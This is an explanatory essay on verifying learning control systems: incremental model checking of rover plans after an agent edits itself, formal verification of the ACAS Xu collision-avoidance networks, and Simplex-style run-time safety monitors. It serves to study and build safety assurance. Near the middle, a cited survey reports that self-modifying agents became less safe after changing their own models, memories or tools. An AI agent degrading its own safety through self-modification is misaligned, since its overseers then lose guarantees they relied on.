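The engineers of the F-15 controller limited the neural network's commands because they could not be sure what it would learn. Diana Gordon, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, instead let agents edit their own plans while in use, and had them prove after each edit that the new plan still had the required properties.

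In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) wanted agents to be adaptive, predictable and timely. These demands conflict because learning makes an agent harder to predict, and the verification that can restore predictability is slow. A robot may need its new plan within seconds, so most of her work went into making reverification fast.

Even very simple learning can cause the problem. Soar is a software architecture for agents that act on if-then rules. Its learning mechanism, chunking, saves the solution to a subproblem as a new rule so that the agent doesn't have to solve it again. Gordon says in a footnote that adding chunking can substantially reduce a system's predictability. She cites a personal communication from members of the Soar project, so this is the opinion of experienced builders, not a measurement.

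### Weld and Etzioni's call for safe agents

The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, called for a practical way to make real agents obey such a law before anyone released them. They gave the example of a software agent that is told to free some disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

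Their remedy was to check each action before adding it to a plan. Suppose the user has forbidden deleting any file that is not on a backup tape, and the planner considers deleting "paper.tex". The planner compares each effect of the action with the constraint and finds a conflict. It can then copy the file to tape first, or drop the action and look for another way to free the space. If an action does harm only under certain conditions, the planner can instead prevent those conditions. The constraint overrides the user's order, so if deleting valuable files is the only way to free the space, the agent must refuse.

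The basic check is fast, since its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. But Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent starts with complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result. Gordon responded to their call by addressing groups of agents whose plans change after the first check.

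### Two rovers and a lander

Her example is an invented mission to another planet. A far rover, F, collects samples and delivers them to an intermediate rover, I, which passes them to a lander, L. L also transmits data to Earth. Each agent's plan is a finite-state automaton, a fixed set of states with conditions for moving between them. F is either collecting or delivering, I is either receiving or delivering, and L is transmitting, receiving or pausing.

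At every time step, each agent takes an action that its current state permits, observes what the others did, and moves to its next state. This is the lander's complete plan:

| Lander's state | Action it takes | Next state if I is receiving | Next state if I is delivering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitting | Transmit | Receiving | Transmitting |
| Transmitting | Pause | Pausing | Transmitting |
| Receiving | Receive | Transmitting | Receiving |
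| Pausing | Pause | Receiving | Transmitting |

The first two rows give the lander a choice, and the plan doesn't specify how to make it. The lander might use its sensors, a hand-written rule or a learned one. A proof about the plan covers every permitted choice, so engineers can change how the lander chooses without rechecking the plan.

Gordon wanted the group to have two properties:

- **P1:** I never delivers while L transmits. Otherwise the lander might have to take in new data while sending older data to Earth.
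- **P2:** Whenever F delivers, L eventually receives.

P1 is a safety property of the kind she calls Invariance, which forbids an action or a combination of actions. P2 is a liveness property of the kind she calls Response, which requires that a trigger eventually lead to a response.

Checking either property requires combining the three agents' plans, because both properties concern what the agents do together. The combined plan, called the product plan, has one joint state for every combination of individual states, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states here. The agents can also combine their actions in 12 ways. The product plan contains a transition between two joint states only if some joint action satisfies all three agents' conditions for it.

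For example, suppose F is collecting, I is receiving and L is transmitting. If F now delivers, I receives and L transmits, then F and I both move to their delivering states and L moves to receiving.

The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, because each new agent multiplies the total by the number of states in its own plan. Ten agents with three states each have 59,049 joint states, and twenty have about 3.5 billion.

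### Searching every reachable state

Model checking is an automatic search through all the states a system can reach. To check P1, the program begins at each permitted starting state, follows every transition, and marks the joint states it has visited to avoid repeating work. If it finds an action in which I delivers while L transmits, it reports a violation. If it runs out of new states without finding one, P1 holds in every run of the plan.

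P2 needs a different search because no finite test can show that the lander will never receive. The plan has finitely many states, so any endless run that violates P2 must repeat some of them in a loop. The program adds a small automaton to the product plan, as if it were a fourth agent. This automaton enters a "bad" state when F delivers and leaves it when L receives. The program then looks for a reachable loop that passes through a bad state. If it finds one, the agents could repeat that loop forever without the lander receiving anything.

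Gordon's model checker found that the original plans had both properties. She doubted that most readers could tell this from the diagrams, even though they showed so few states. She also cited a practical case in which a model checker found a serious error in a system for protecting buildings from earthquakes. The error would have made the vibrations worse.

By then, researchers had checked one system with 10¹²⁰ states using techniques that shrink the search. But many of these techniques applied only to certain systems, few were fully automatic, and none was designed for rapid rechecking after learning.

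### How one agent's edit can break a group property

Suppose the lander learns to keep transmitting, perhaps to clear a backlog of data. This edit changes one entry in the first row of its plan, so that when the lander transmits while I is receiving, it now stays in its transmitting state instead of moving to receiving.

| | Original plan | Edited plan |
|---|---|---|
| Joint state | F collecting, I receiving, L transmitting | The same |
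| Joint action | F delivers, I receives, L transmits | The same |
| Next joint state | F delivering, I delivering, **L receiving** | F delivering, I delivering, **L transmitting** |
| What I and L can do next | I delivers, L receives | I delivers, L transmits or pauses |

In the last column, agent I must deliver because its delivering state allows no other action. If the lander transmits, the group violates P1.

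Gordon identified the newly reachable joint state, in which I delivers while L transmits. Her plans also imply that each stays in its state as long as the other does. Both can therefore remain there forever without the lander ever receiving, so the edit also breaks P2.

The edit gave the lander no new action and left both rovers' plans unchanged. P1 had held because the lander switched to receiving at the same step as the rover switched to delivering. Anyone who examined only the lander's plan would have missed this coupling, just as the parcel robot's team missed the planner's dependence on a score of 0.8.

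### Edits that need no recheck

An agent could recheck the whole product plan after every edit, but Gordon first asked which edits could never cause a violation. She considered four basic edits: deleting a transition, narrowing the condition for one, adding a transition, and broadening the condition for one. Larger edits combine these. The lander's edit, for example, removed a condition from one transition and added it to another.

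| Edit | Invariance, one shared plan | Response, one shared plan | Either kind, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition or an action, or narrow a condition | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Move a condition to another existing transition, or to one that stays in the current state | Preserved | Recheck | Recheck |
| Add a transition or an action, broaden a condition, or move a condition to a new transition that leads to a different state | Recheck | Recheck | Recheck |

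"One shared plan" covers both a single agent's plan and a joint plan that a whole group follows. When agents have separate plans, each agent edits its own, as the lander did.

To prove the first row, let *A* be the set of all endless action sequences that the plan allows before the edit, and *B* the set it allows afterwards. Deleting a transition or narrowing its condition can only remove sequences, so everything in *B* is also in *A*. If every sequence in *A* has the property, so does every sequence in *B*. The argument also applies to separate plans, because narrowing one agent's plan can only remove sequences from the product.

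This result holds for Response properties even if an edit deletes a transition on the only route from F's delivery to L's receipt, making the response unreachable. The proof covers only sequences that go on forever, and the agents can no longer continue along that route. A real rover would be stuck, so Gordon required the learner to keep each plan complete, meaning that an agent always has a next state whatever the others do.

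If its transmitter breaks, for example, the lander can delete the action "transmit" without rechecking anything. Pausing is then its only action in that state. But an agent that kept deleting actions would end with a plan that allowed nothing and satisfied every property. She acknowledged that the learner must also check that its plan is not useless, and was still working on a fast way to do so.

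The second row needs a recheck for Response properties because the edit can break them. Suppose action *a* must always lead to action *d*, and the plan ensures this because *a* moves the agent to a state that leads to *d*. If the agent learns to stay where it is after *a*, it can repeat *a* forever and never perform *d*. The same edit cannot break an Invariance property in a single plan, because it makes no new action reachable.

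When the agents have separate plans, even that guarantee no longer holds. The product plan has a transition only where the agents' conditions overlap. Broadening the condition on an existing transition in one agent's plan, such as the lander's, may make it overlap with another agent's condition for the first time. This adds a new transition between joint states to the product plan and can make previously unreachable states reachable.

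### Rechecking only what the edit could affect

For the remaining edits, Gordon developed incremental reverification, which reuses the earlier result and checks only what the edit could have affected. In her main design, the agent with the most computing power, such as the lander, rechecks plans for the group. The methods assume that the old plan had the property being checked. They save time in up to three ways.

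The method first reduces the work by rebuilding only part of the product plan. Her program stores the plan as a table with one entry for each pair of joint state and joint action, so the rover example has 12 × 12 = 144 entries. If the lander changes its response to one joint action in one state, only four entries need updating, one for each joint state that contains this lander state. The earlier edit altered eight entries because it covered two joint actions, as F could be either collecting or delivering. With three agents of 45 states each and 12 joint actions, the full table has 1,093,500 entries, and a single change affects 2,025.

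The second saving comes from narrowing the search, which starts only from joint states that contain the edited state and that the earlier check had reached, and follows the changed transition first. This works for Invariance properties and for properties that, like P2, require a later event, but not for a requirement such as "the lander transmits only if it has previously received", because a search that starts partway through a run does not cover what happened earlier.

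In the worst case, a new transition opens a route to every joint state, and this second method may then have to examine as many table entries as a full search.

The third method avoids searching, but it applies only when the edit broadens an existing transition in a shared plan. The transition already led to the same next state, so the only new possibility is the added action. For an Invariance property, the program checks whether the property forbids that action. The running time of this check depends on the length of the conditions, not the number of states.

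For a Response property, the quick test never accepts an edit that breaks the property, but it sometimes rejects a harmless one. Suppose the agents could previously make a transition only when the lander received, and the edit also lets them make it when the lander pauses. The test rejects the edit because the group might now skip the required response. It does not check later steps of the plan, where the lander might always receive.

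### What the half-billion-fold speed-up means

Gordon tested the methods on randomly generated plans for three agents with 25 or 45 states each. She used five Invariance and five Response properties, with six runs for each. The table gives average times for the 45-state plans on a Sun workstation of the period.

| Edit and property | Full recheck | Fastest incremental method | Approximate speed-up |
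|---|---|---|---|
| Any single change, Invariance | 0.40 s | Under 0.002 s | Over 200 times |
| Any single change, Response | 0.77 s | 0.093 s | 8 times |
| Broadened condition, Invariance | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s | 100,000 times |
| Broadened condition, Response | 2,870 s | 0.000006 s | 480 million times |

The half-billion-fold speed-up she reported comes from the last row, which compares the quick test with a full search that took about 48 minutes. The quick test makes a few simple comparisons.

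The full search was so slow largely because it listed every violation, 12,553 on average, and ran another search for a loop from each bad state. In the experiments on general changes, where none of the random edits broke a property, the same kind of search took only about 0.2 seconds on plans of this size, not counting the time to rebuild the product. Stopping the full search at the first violation would probably have made the difference in time much smaller. The two methods also did different jobs, since the quick test only determines whether to avoid the edit.

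The quick test was also often wrong. It rejected 22 of the 30 edits to the 45-state plans, and half of its predictions were false alarms. Gordon replied that an agent could try a long sequence of edits in the time one full search takes. That helps if many different edits would be acceptable, but it helps less if a rover with a broken part needs one particular change and the test wrongly rejects it. She also suggested following each rejection with a full search, which would remove the false alarms but could take 48 minutes.

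The general incremental search took 2,424 seconds on this last problem, little better than the full search, and the difference could have been due to chance. The 200-fold and 8-fold figures better indicate what an agent could expect from a general edit, although they too come from small random plans.

Later work uses the same principle. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) describes regression model checking, in which a program saves its search of an earlier software version and re-examines only the parts that a change could affect. *Learning to Formulate* (2026) applies incremental checking to an agent that designs and repeatedly revises hardware and software for AI systems. In a five-step matrix multiplication problem, reusing old proofs cut queries to the proof program from 92 to 27 and made checking 2.5 times faster.

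That method is sound only if the system has a complete record of which results depend on which others, with no circular dependencies. If the record omits a coupling, the system may keep a proof that no longer holds. Gordon's product plan includes every coupling that the individual plans describe, so it needs no separate record, but it grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Limits of the guarantee

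The proofs apply to a simplified model of the rovers, in which all agents act at the same time steps and correctly observe, or learn by message, the actions that matter to them. If a message from I arrived late, the real lander could move to the wrong state, even though its plan had passed every check. Continuous quantities, such as the distance between two rovers, would also need to be divided into a finite number of ranges, and finer ranges would mean more states to search.

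The method does not handle probabilities or deadlines. P2 requires only that the lander eventually receive, so a ten-year delay would satisfy it. The agents must also take turns learning, one edit at a time, and Gordon left open whether incremental checking would still save time if an agent made several changes at once.

Designers must also state the right properties in advance, because a model checker can prove that a plan has a property but not that the property expresses what they wanted. This is difficult even in this small example. In one of her example runs, F delivers to I, and L performs its "receive" action at the same step. This satisfies P2, although I has not yet passed anything to the lander. To ensure that samples arrive, the designers would need a property that also mentions I's delivery.

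Unplanned changes are harder still. *Runtime Semantic Discovery for Evolving Action Alphabets* (2026) points out that incremental methods generally rely on knowing what changed, or at least on having the old and new versions to compare. It studies a case in which a monitor sees only a stream of actions and must work out whether an unfamiliar action plays the same role as a known one. The rovers avoid this problem because each agent knows which edit it made.

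If an edit fails its check, the agent can return to the old plan and try another edit, or fix the new plan another way, but Gordon left methods for fixing it to future research. The old plan may no longer be suitable, since the agent may have needed to learn because the world changed or a part broke. Fast reverification therefore does not ensure that the agent finds a usable plan in time.

### Spears's later preference for run-time checking

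Gordon later published under the name Diana Spears, and her work under that name includes a chapter on the same subject, *Assuring the Behavior of Adaptive Agents* (2006). In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser for MIRI, she said that logic-based methods had always been hard to scale to complex real problems. She repeated the half-billion figure but noted that her plans were tiny compared with those that real agents would use. Over her career, she had come to prefer run-time checking, in which a monitor watches the system in use.

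Researchers who followed up her work moved in a similar direction. After she gave a talk at NASA's Ames Research Center around 2000, a group there began to check learning systems against reference models during operation, using measures such as stability instead of logical properties. John Rushby's group at the research institute SRI International first continued with model checking, then later moved towards monitoring performance.

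In 2000, however, Gordon had given a good reason not to rely on run-time checks alone. Blocking a forbidden action does not ensure that the rest of the plan still works. Suppose the lander is using its edited plan, and a monitor protects P1 by preventing it from transmitting whenever I delivers. The lander must then pause, and I returns to receiving as though it had completed its delivery. The lander's plan keeps it in its transmitting state, so this sequence can repeat forever. If it does, the monitor will prevent every violation of P1, but the lander will never receive a sample. Verification would reveal this loop before the agents used the plan.

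She told MIRI that she preferred a design with two levels. At the lower level, robots would move as if physical forces pushed and pulled them, so a disturbed formation would tend to restore itself. At the higher level, a monitor would enforce strict limits where necessary. She wanted monitors and shut-off mechanisms to be separate from the system they guarded, as on the F-15, and disconnected from the internet. She considered self-repair the most important subject for future research, and did not think anyone could guarantee complete safety at all times.

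### Repairing a controller one rule at a time

*Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) examines how to repair a controller that consists of a finite list of rules and keeps a log of the reasons for its actions. Explicit tests detect particular kinds of failure, and each failure triggers a predefined edit, which adds a rule, deletes one or changes the order of priority. The procedure then tests the repaired controller on held-out simulations or on copies of the same starting situation. The aim is to find out which failures the procedure can detect, repair or reject without relying on unrestricted human judgement.

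The experiments used a simplified inventory problem, in which a controller orders stock with limited money, and they had three outcomes:

- When a shortage of resources caused the failure, no single rule edit could repair it.
- Some edits helped partly, but the procedure rejected them because the controller still missed a required threshold or broke another limit.
- One edit succeeded. It repaired orders that had become erratic after the removal of a rule that smoothed them.

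The rejections are useful evidence that the procedure does not accept every apparent improvement. The successful repair is weaker evidence, because the fault came from removing a single rule, so a one-rule edit was likely to be enough. Garrone describes the contribution as methodological. Despite the word "verification" in the title, the procedure only tests repairs in simulation and does not prove that a repaired controller will behave correctly in every possible run. Model checking could prove this for a small finite plan.

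*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) is a closer successor to the rover work and combines model checking with plans from a language model. The language model writes a list of rules after seeing a few small problems, such as grids of about 10 × 10 squares. Before each new task, the model checker PRISM calculates whether the rules meet the requirements, and the system uses them only if they do. PRISM can handle probabilities, which the rovers' model checker could not. The rules stay fixed once written, so the check does not have to keep up with continual edits.

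Agents that keep modifying themselves remain a harder case. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) finds reports that agents became less safe after changing their models, their memories, their tools or their workflows. For example, the rate of unsafe completions on the RiOSWorld test rose from 39.5% to 55.3% for SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The survey treats it as an open question whether such agents can preserve a safety property through repeated changes without human input.

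For small finite plans, Gordon's method can preserve a safety property as the agent learns, provided that people have stated the property beforehand. The first plan has the property, and the agent accepts an edit only if the resulting plan has it too, so every later plan has it. An agent built on a large language model has no comparably small list of states to search.

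## Neural networks that replace an aircraft collision-avoidance table

Gordon could recheck a rover's plan after an edit because the plan had a finite list of states. A neural network that steers an aircraft has no such list, because inputs like distance and speed vary continuously. One of the most popular test cases for verifying such networks is a set of 45 small networks that advise a drone how to avoid other aircraft. They stop learning before anyone installs them, so a proof about them holds until someone retrains them.

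### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System for unmanned aircraft, works from seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

It uses these to score five advisories and issues the best one each second. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are left and right turns, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

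To produce these scores, engineers described how aircraft move, set penalties for near-collisions and needless alerts, and had a computer calculate the best advisory for millions of situations. The resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. A version reduced to 120 million situations still took up more than 2 GB, while the older computers that regulators had already certified for aircraft needed something smaller than about 120 MB.

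Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce the table's scores. But evaluating the network took 50 times as long as looking up the table, and with 30 intruders nearby the system might need hundreds of evaluations a second. They therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Only one of these networks runs for each evaluation, which made the set slightly faster than the table.

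In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision rate of 1.45 in 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. They reversed the direction of a turn in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table.

An earlier version had reversed in 4.4%, because of an unplanned coupling between the network's scores and the penalties engineers use to tune ACAS Xu. Engineers set these penalties by hand and add them to the scores during use, for instance to stop a strong turn from ending too early. The training method had widened the gap between the best advisory and the runner-up, so penalties large enough to change the table's advice often failed to change the network's. The penalties depended on the scale of the scores, as the parcel robot's braking threshold did. Julian and colleagues reduced the problem by including the penalties when they worked out which advisory the network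 should prefer.

A network can also agree well with the table on average but poorly in the situations that matter most. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the table advised no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of situations where it advised a turn. Some of the disagreement may come from a difference in versions, because these tables cover about 450 million situations instead of 120 million.

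Boniol and colleagues also compressed the tables without learning. A binary decision diagram stores a table as a sequence of yes-or-no tests and merges the parts that repeat. Each of the five tables shrank to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, with every advisory preserved exactly, so a neural network is no longer needed to meet the memory limit for a single intruder. But the diagrams leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to weigh several intruders against each other.

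### Why each unit can double the work

Each network that researchers have tried to verify contains 300 rectified linear units. A unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. If we knew which case applied to every unit, the network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard algorithm called the simplex method could efficiently find an input that meets given limits or show that none exists. But with two possible cases per unit, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

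*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method so that it usually skips most of these combinations. To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If the search ends without finding one, the property holds for every input in the stated range.

A network with two units shows how the search works. Its input is *x*. The first unit receives *x*, the second receives −*x*, and the output *y* is the sum of what the two units put out. Suppose we ask whether an *x* between 0 and 1 can produce a *y* between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and repairs one violation at a time:

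| Repair | *x* | Unit 1 in | Unit 1 out | Unit 2 in | Unit 2 out | *y* | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | *y* is below 0.5 |
| Raise *y* and unit 1's output | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Unit 1 turns 0 into 0.5 |
| Raise unit 1's input | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Unit 1's input differs from *x* |
| Raise *x* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Unit 2's input differs from −*x* |
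| Lower unit 2's input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The answer is yes, with *x* = 0.5, and the program never had to split the problem into cases.

Suppose we want to prove that *y* stays below 1.5 whenever *x* is between −1 and 1. Each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so simple bounds only show that *y* is at most 2. The program therefore splits on unit 1. If unit 1's input is positive or zero, so is *x*, so unit 2 outputs 0 and *y* equals *x*. If unit 1's input is negative, it outputs 0 and *y* equals −*x*. In both cases *y* is at most 1, so the property holds. The program needed only these two cases, although two units could have required four.

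Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units often determined the state of all the others.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on just one. The times are totals for the runs that finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
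| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3. An intruder ahead and approaching always triggers a turn | 42 | All proved | 8 |
| 4. An intruder ahead and moving away more slowly always triggers a turn | 42 | All proved | 3 |
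| 5. An intruder close by on the left triggers a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. A sufficiently distant intruder triggers no turn | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. With large vertical separation, there is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or no turn | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| 9. A nearby intruder can change "weak right" to "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
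| 10. A distant intruder triggers no turn, in a second region | 1 | Proved | 6 |

The violation of property 8 was a real error, which simulations had also revealed, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. Boniol and colleagues later found that the corresponding table satisfies the property, which supports the view that the compression introduced the error. But the researchers judged the behaviour behind the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the property was at fault.

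Four of the ten properties (1, 2, 5 and 7) also fail on at least one of the tables that Boniol and colleagues examined. They checked some properties on tables for previous advisories that the 2017 tests had left out, so these failures do not contradict the earlier proofs. Engineers still have to decide whether the table or the property describes what the aircraft should do.

### The scale of verification in 2026

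*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that eleven teams took part, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). The benchmarks still include ACAS Xu, with 186 checks and a limit of 116 seconds each, or six hours in total. The runs that Reluplex finished in 2017 took about ten days.

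The winning program, α,β-CROWN, computes upper and lower bounds for the network's units on a graphics processor and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. Verification has advanced less than that size suggests, because some of the problems set for VGG-16 allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers in the contest have two or three layers, because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. A benchmark on chatbot safety covers a classifier with 128 hidden units that takes a language model's encoding of a sentence as input, but not the language model itself.

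Even the best program cannot always determine whether small changes to an image could alter a classifier's answer. In one set of tests, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image to do this for classifiers that the researchers had trained to make such proofs easier. It ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 tasks, and on 14% of those for the hardest classifier. That classifier labelled 85% of images correctly, but the program could prove the correct answer stable for only 60%.

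The verifiers can also be wrong. A team loses 150 points for a false result and gains 10 for a correct one, and some benchmarks contain hidden violations to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof. Rounding is a persistent problem because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round each result. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules in 2026 after finding that the old ones could accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same question. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed, and although it checked the accumulated error, it did not guarantee that its proofs were sound.

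### From the network to the aircraft

A proof about one network covers a single calculation. Property 3 guarantees that an approaching intruder straight ahead triggers a turn, but not that the turn comes early enough or that the next advisory won't reverse it. Each advisory also changes the aircraft's situation and determines which network runs next. Proving that the aircraft is safe means analysing this whole cycle, which engineers call a closed loop.

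Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, checked whether near-collisions could occur with two simplified systems, one that advised climbing or descending and one that advised turning. They divided all situations into small cells and used a network verifier to find every advisory the network could give in each cell. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this until either a near-collision became reachable or the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

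Both systems passed under restrictive assumptions. The turning system, for example, had one fixed speed for each aircraft, and checking its networks still took 227 processor-hours. The method is deliberately cautious in assuming that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it, so the real system may be safe even if the proof fails.

The proof for the climbing system no longer held when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late. Suppose the intruder is slightly above and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. The aircraft rises past the intruder, so the system now advises a climb, just as the pilot may be starting to descend. The advice can keep reversing until the aircraft come too close. Adding a hand-written rule that prevented a second reversal restored the proof.

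Errors of up to 5% in the measured position caused similar trouble for the turning system. In many cells, both a strong left and a strong right turn became possible, so the analysis could not rule out endless reversals. Julian and Kochenderfer suggested limiting reversals here too.

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) analysed the ACAS Xu networks themselves, including the switching between them. They assumed that the drone and the intruder flew at fixed speeds and at the same height, that the intruder flew straight, and that the drone detected it when it was 8,000 feet away. After 12 days of computing, they had proved that the drone would stay safe in 90.3% of the possible starting situations. This proportion fell to about 75% when the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right. They suggested a monitor that would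 switch to a more robust controller in any starting situation that had not been proved safe.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) covered the full range of speeds and found outright failures. They worked backwards from every possible near-collision to see whether the aircraft could have started safely apart. They rounded each situation to a point on a grid before giving it to a network, so the program only had to run the networks at a finite list of points, much as Gordon's model checker went through a list of states. Whenever the program found a near-collision, they replayed the encounter on the original system without rounding.

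The search usually found a real failure in under a minute, even with perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flew straight. In one encounter, the drone was slow and the intruder fast, so a turn at the system's maximum range came too late. In another, the drone was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

A third failure may come from the way the system expresses direction. An intruder directly behind the drone can be at either −180° or 180°, so a slight movement makes the network's input jump from one end of the scale to the other. When this happened a few seconds before the near-collision, the advice changed from "weak left" to "strong right".

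Random simulation would probably have missed the more unusual failures. For aircraft at the same height, 150 million simulated encounters included no near-collision in which the drone flew faster than 452 feet per second, but Bak and Tran found one at 882. They analysed the networks and not the original table, so they could not tell how many of the failures came from compressing the table into networks. The late turn at maximum range may well come from the design of the system, since they propose fixing it with a longer range and a new "do not turn" advisory.

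The researchers obtained a proof for drones flying at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes. The proof covers a version of the system that rounds its inputs, and it checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. It provides no guarantee for the original networks, but engineers could build the rounding into the aircraft's software so that the system in flight matched the one in the proof.

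### What happens to a proof after retraining

A proof about a network depends on its weights, and retraining can change all of them. If engineers retrain one of the 45 networks to repair property 8, the proofs of its other properties no longer apply, even if the new network still satisfies those properties. Proofs about the other 44 networks remain valid because each concerns only one network. However, a closed-loop proof that includes the retrained network is no longer valid, because different advice in one situation can lead the aircraft into situations it could not reach before.

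After engineers change a verified network, they can rerun the whole verification or reuse parts of the old proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the tree of cases into which the old proof split the problem. The search on the new network starts from a modified version of that tree and favours the splits that worked well before.

In the network with two units, suppose retraining changes the input of unit 1 from *x* to 1.1*x*, and that of unit 2 from −*x* to −0.9*x*. The old proof's split on unit 1 still works, because *y* is at most 1.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, both below 1.5. The program has to recalculate both bounds but does not have to search for a useful split. If retraining had instead changed unit 1's input to 1.6*x*, the first case would fail, and the old tree would lead directly to a counterexample, *x* = 1, which gives *y* = 1.6.

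Rechecking the cases for a real network takes a lot of work. The 2017 proofs of property 1 needed about 37,000 splits per network on average, so reusing such a tree unchanged would leave a similar number of cases to check against the new weights.

The benefit also depends on how much the network has changed. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the approach behind Reluplex to modified networks. If the old network violated the property, the program first looks for a new violation in the same branch of the search tree. If the old network satisfied the property, the program tries to reuse the result for each branch. This avoids much of the work after a small change, but after a large one many results can't be reused, and the search may even take longer than starting from scratch. Retraining to correct a dangerous error could easily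 be a large change, because its purpose is to alter what the network does.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that reuses results between queries about the same network. When it finds that certain units cannot be in certain states together, it records the combination and skips it in later, related queries. This could help with closed-loop analysis, which may require billions of similar queries about neighbouring cells. But the method assumes fixed weights, so the verifier cannot reuse the recorded combinations after the network is retrained.

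## A neural controller for a small power grid, with a safety monitor

Engineers can avoid redoing a proof each time they retrain a neural network by proving properties of the parts around the network instead. The best-known way to do this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s to let engineers upgrade a control system while it was running.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the three components of the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which doesn't need to be verified, normally runs the system. A simpler fallback controller has a proof or other strong evidence of safety. A run-time monitor, called the decision module, checks the system's state and the advanced controller's proposed action. If the action could lead to danger, the monitor switches control to the fallback, and it may switch back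 once the system is safe and stable.

The limiter on NASA's F-15 also disconnected a learning controller, but engineers tuned its limits in a simulator. In Simplex, the switching rule comes from calculating which states the fallback controller can still recover from.

### When to take over from a learned driver

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 m/s towards a fixed obstacle, and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². A car moving at speed *v* and braking at rate *b* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*b*), which here is 400/10 = 40 m. A state is recoverable if the fallback can still prevent a collision from it.

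A state can be safe without being recoverable. At 35 m the car has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns learned control of radio networks, describes confusing safe states with recoverable ones as a common error. A monitor that waits until the system reaches the edge of the safe region will act too late.

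Waiting until exactly 40 m would also be too late, because the monitor checks only every 0.1 s. Suppose it lets the learned controller act for one more step, and the controller accelerates at the car's maximum of 3 m/s². At the next check:

- The car has travelled 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 m.
- Its speed is 20.3 m/s.
- It now needs 20.3²/10 = 41.209 m to stop.

The total is 43.224 m, so the monitor must take over at about 43.2 m. If it checks only every half second, the same calculation gives 56.6 m.

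Engineers have to prove that the monitor in such a design checks often enough, and that the fallback returns the system to a lower level of risk within a set time. Nigam and Talcott (2023) separate these two proofs in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, and their software generates both automatically.

The calculation for the car assumes the worst command the learned controller could give, so it remains valid however often engineers retrain the controller, as long as the car's brakes and engine stay the same.

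### Barrier certificates

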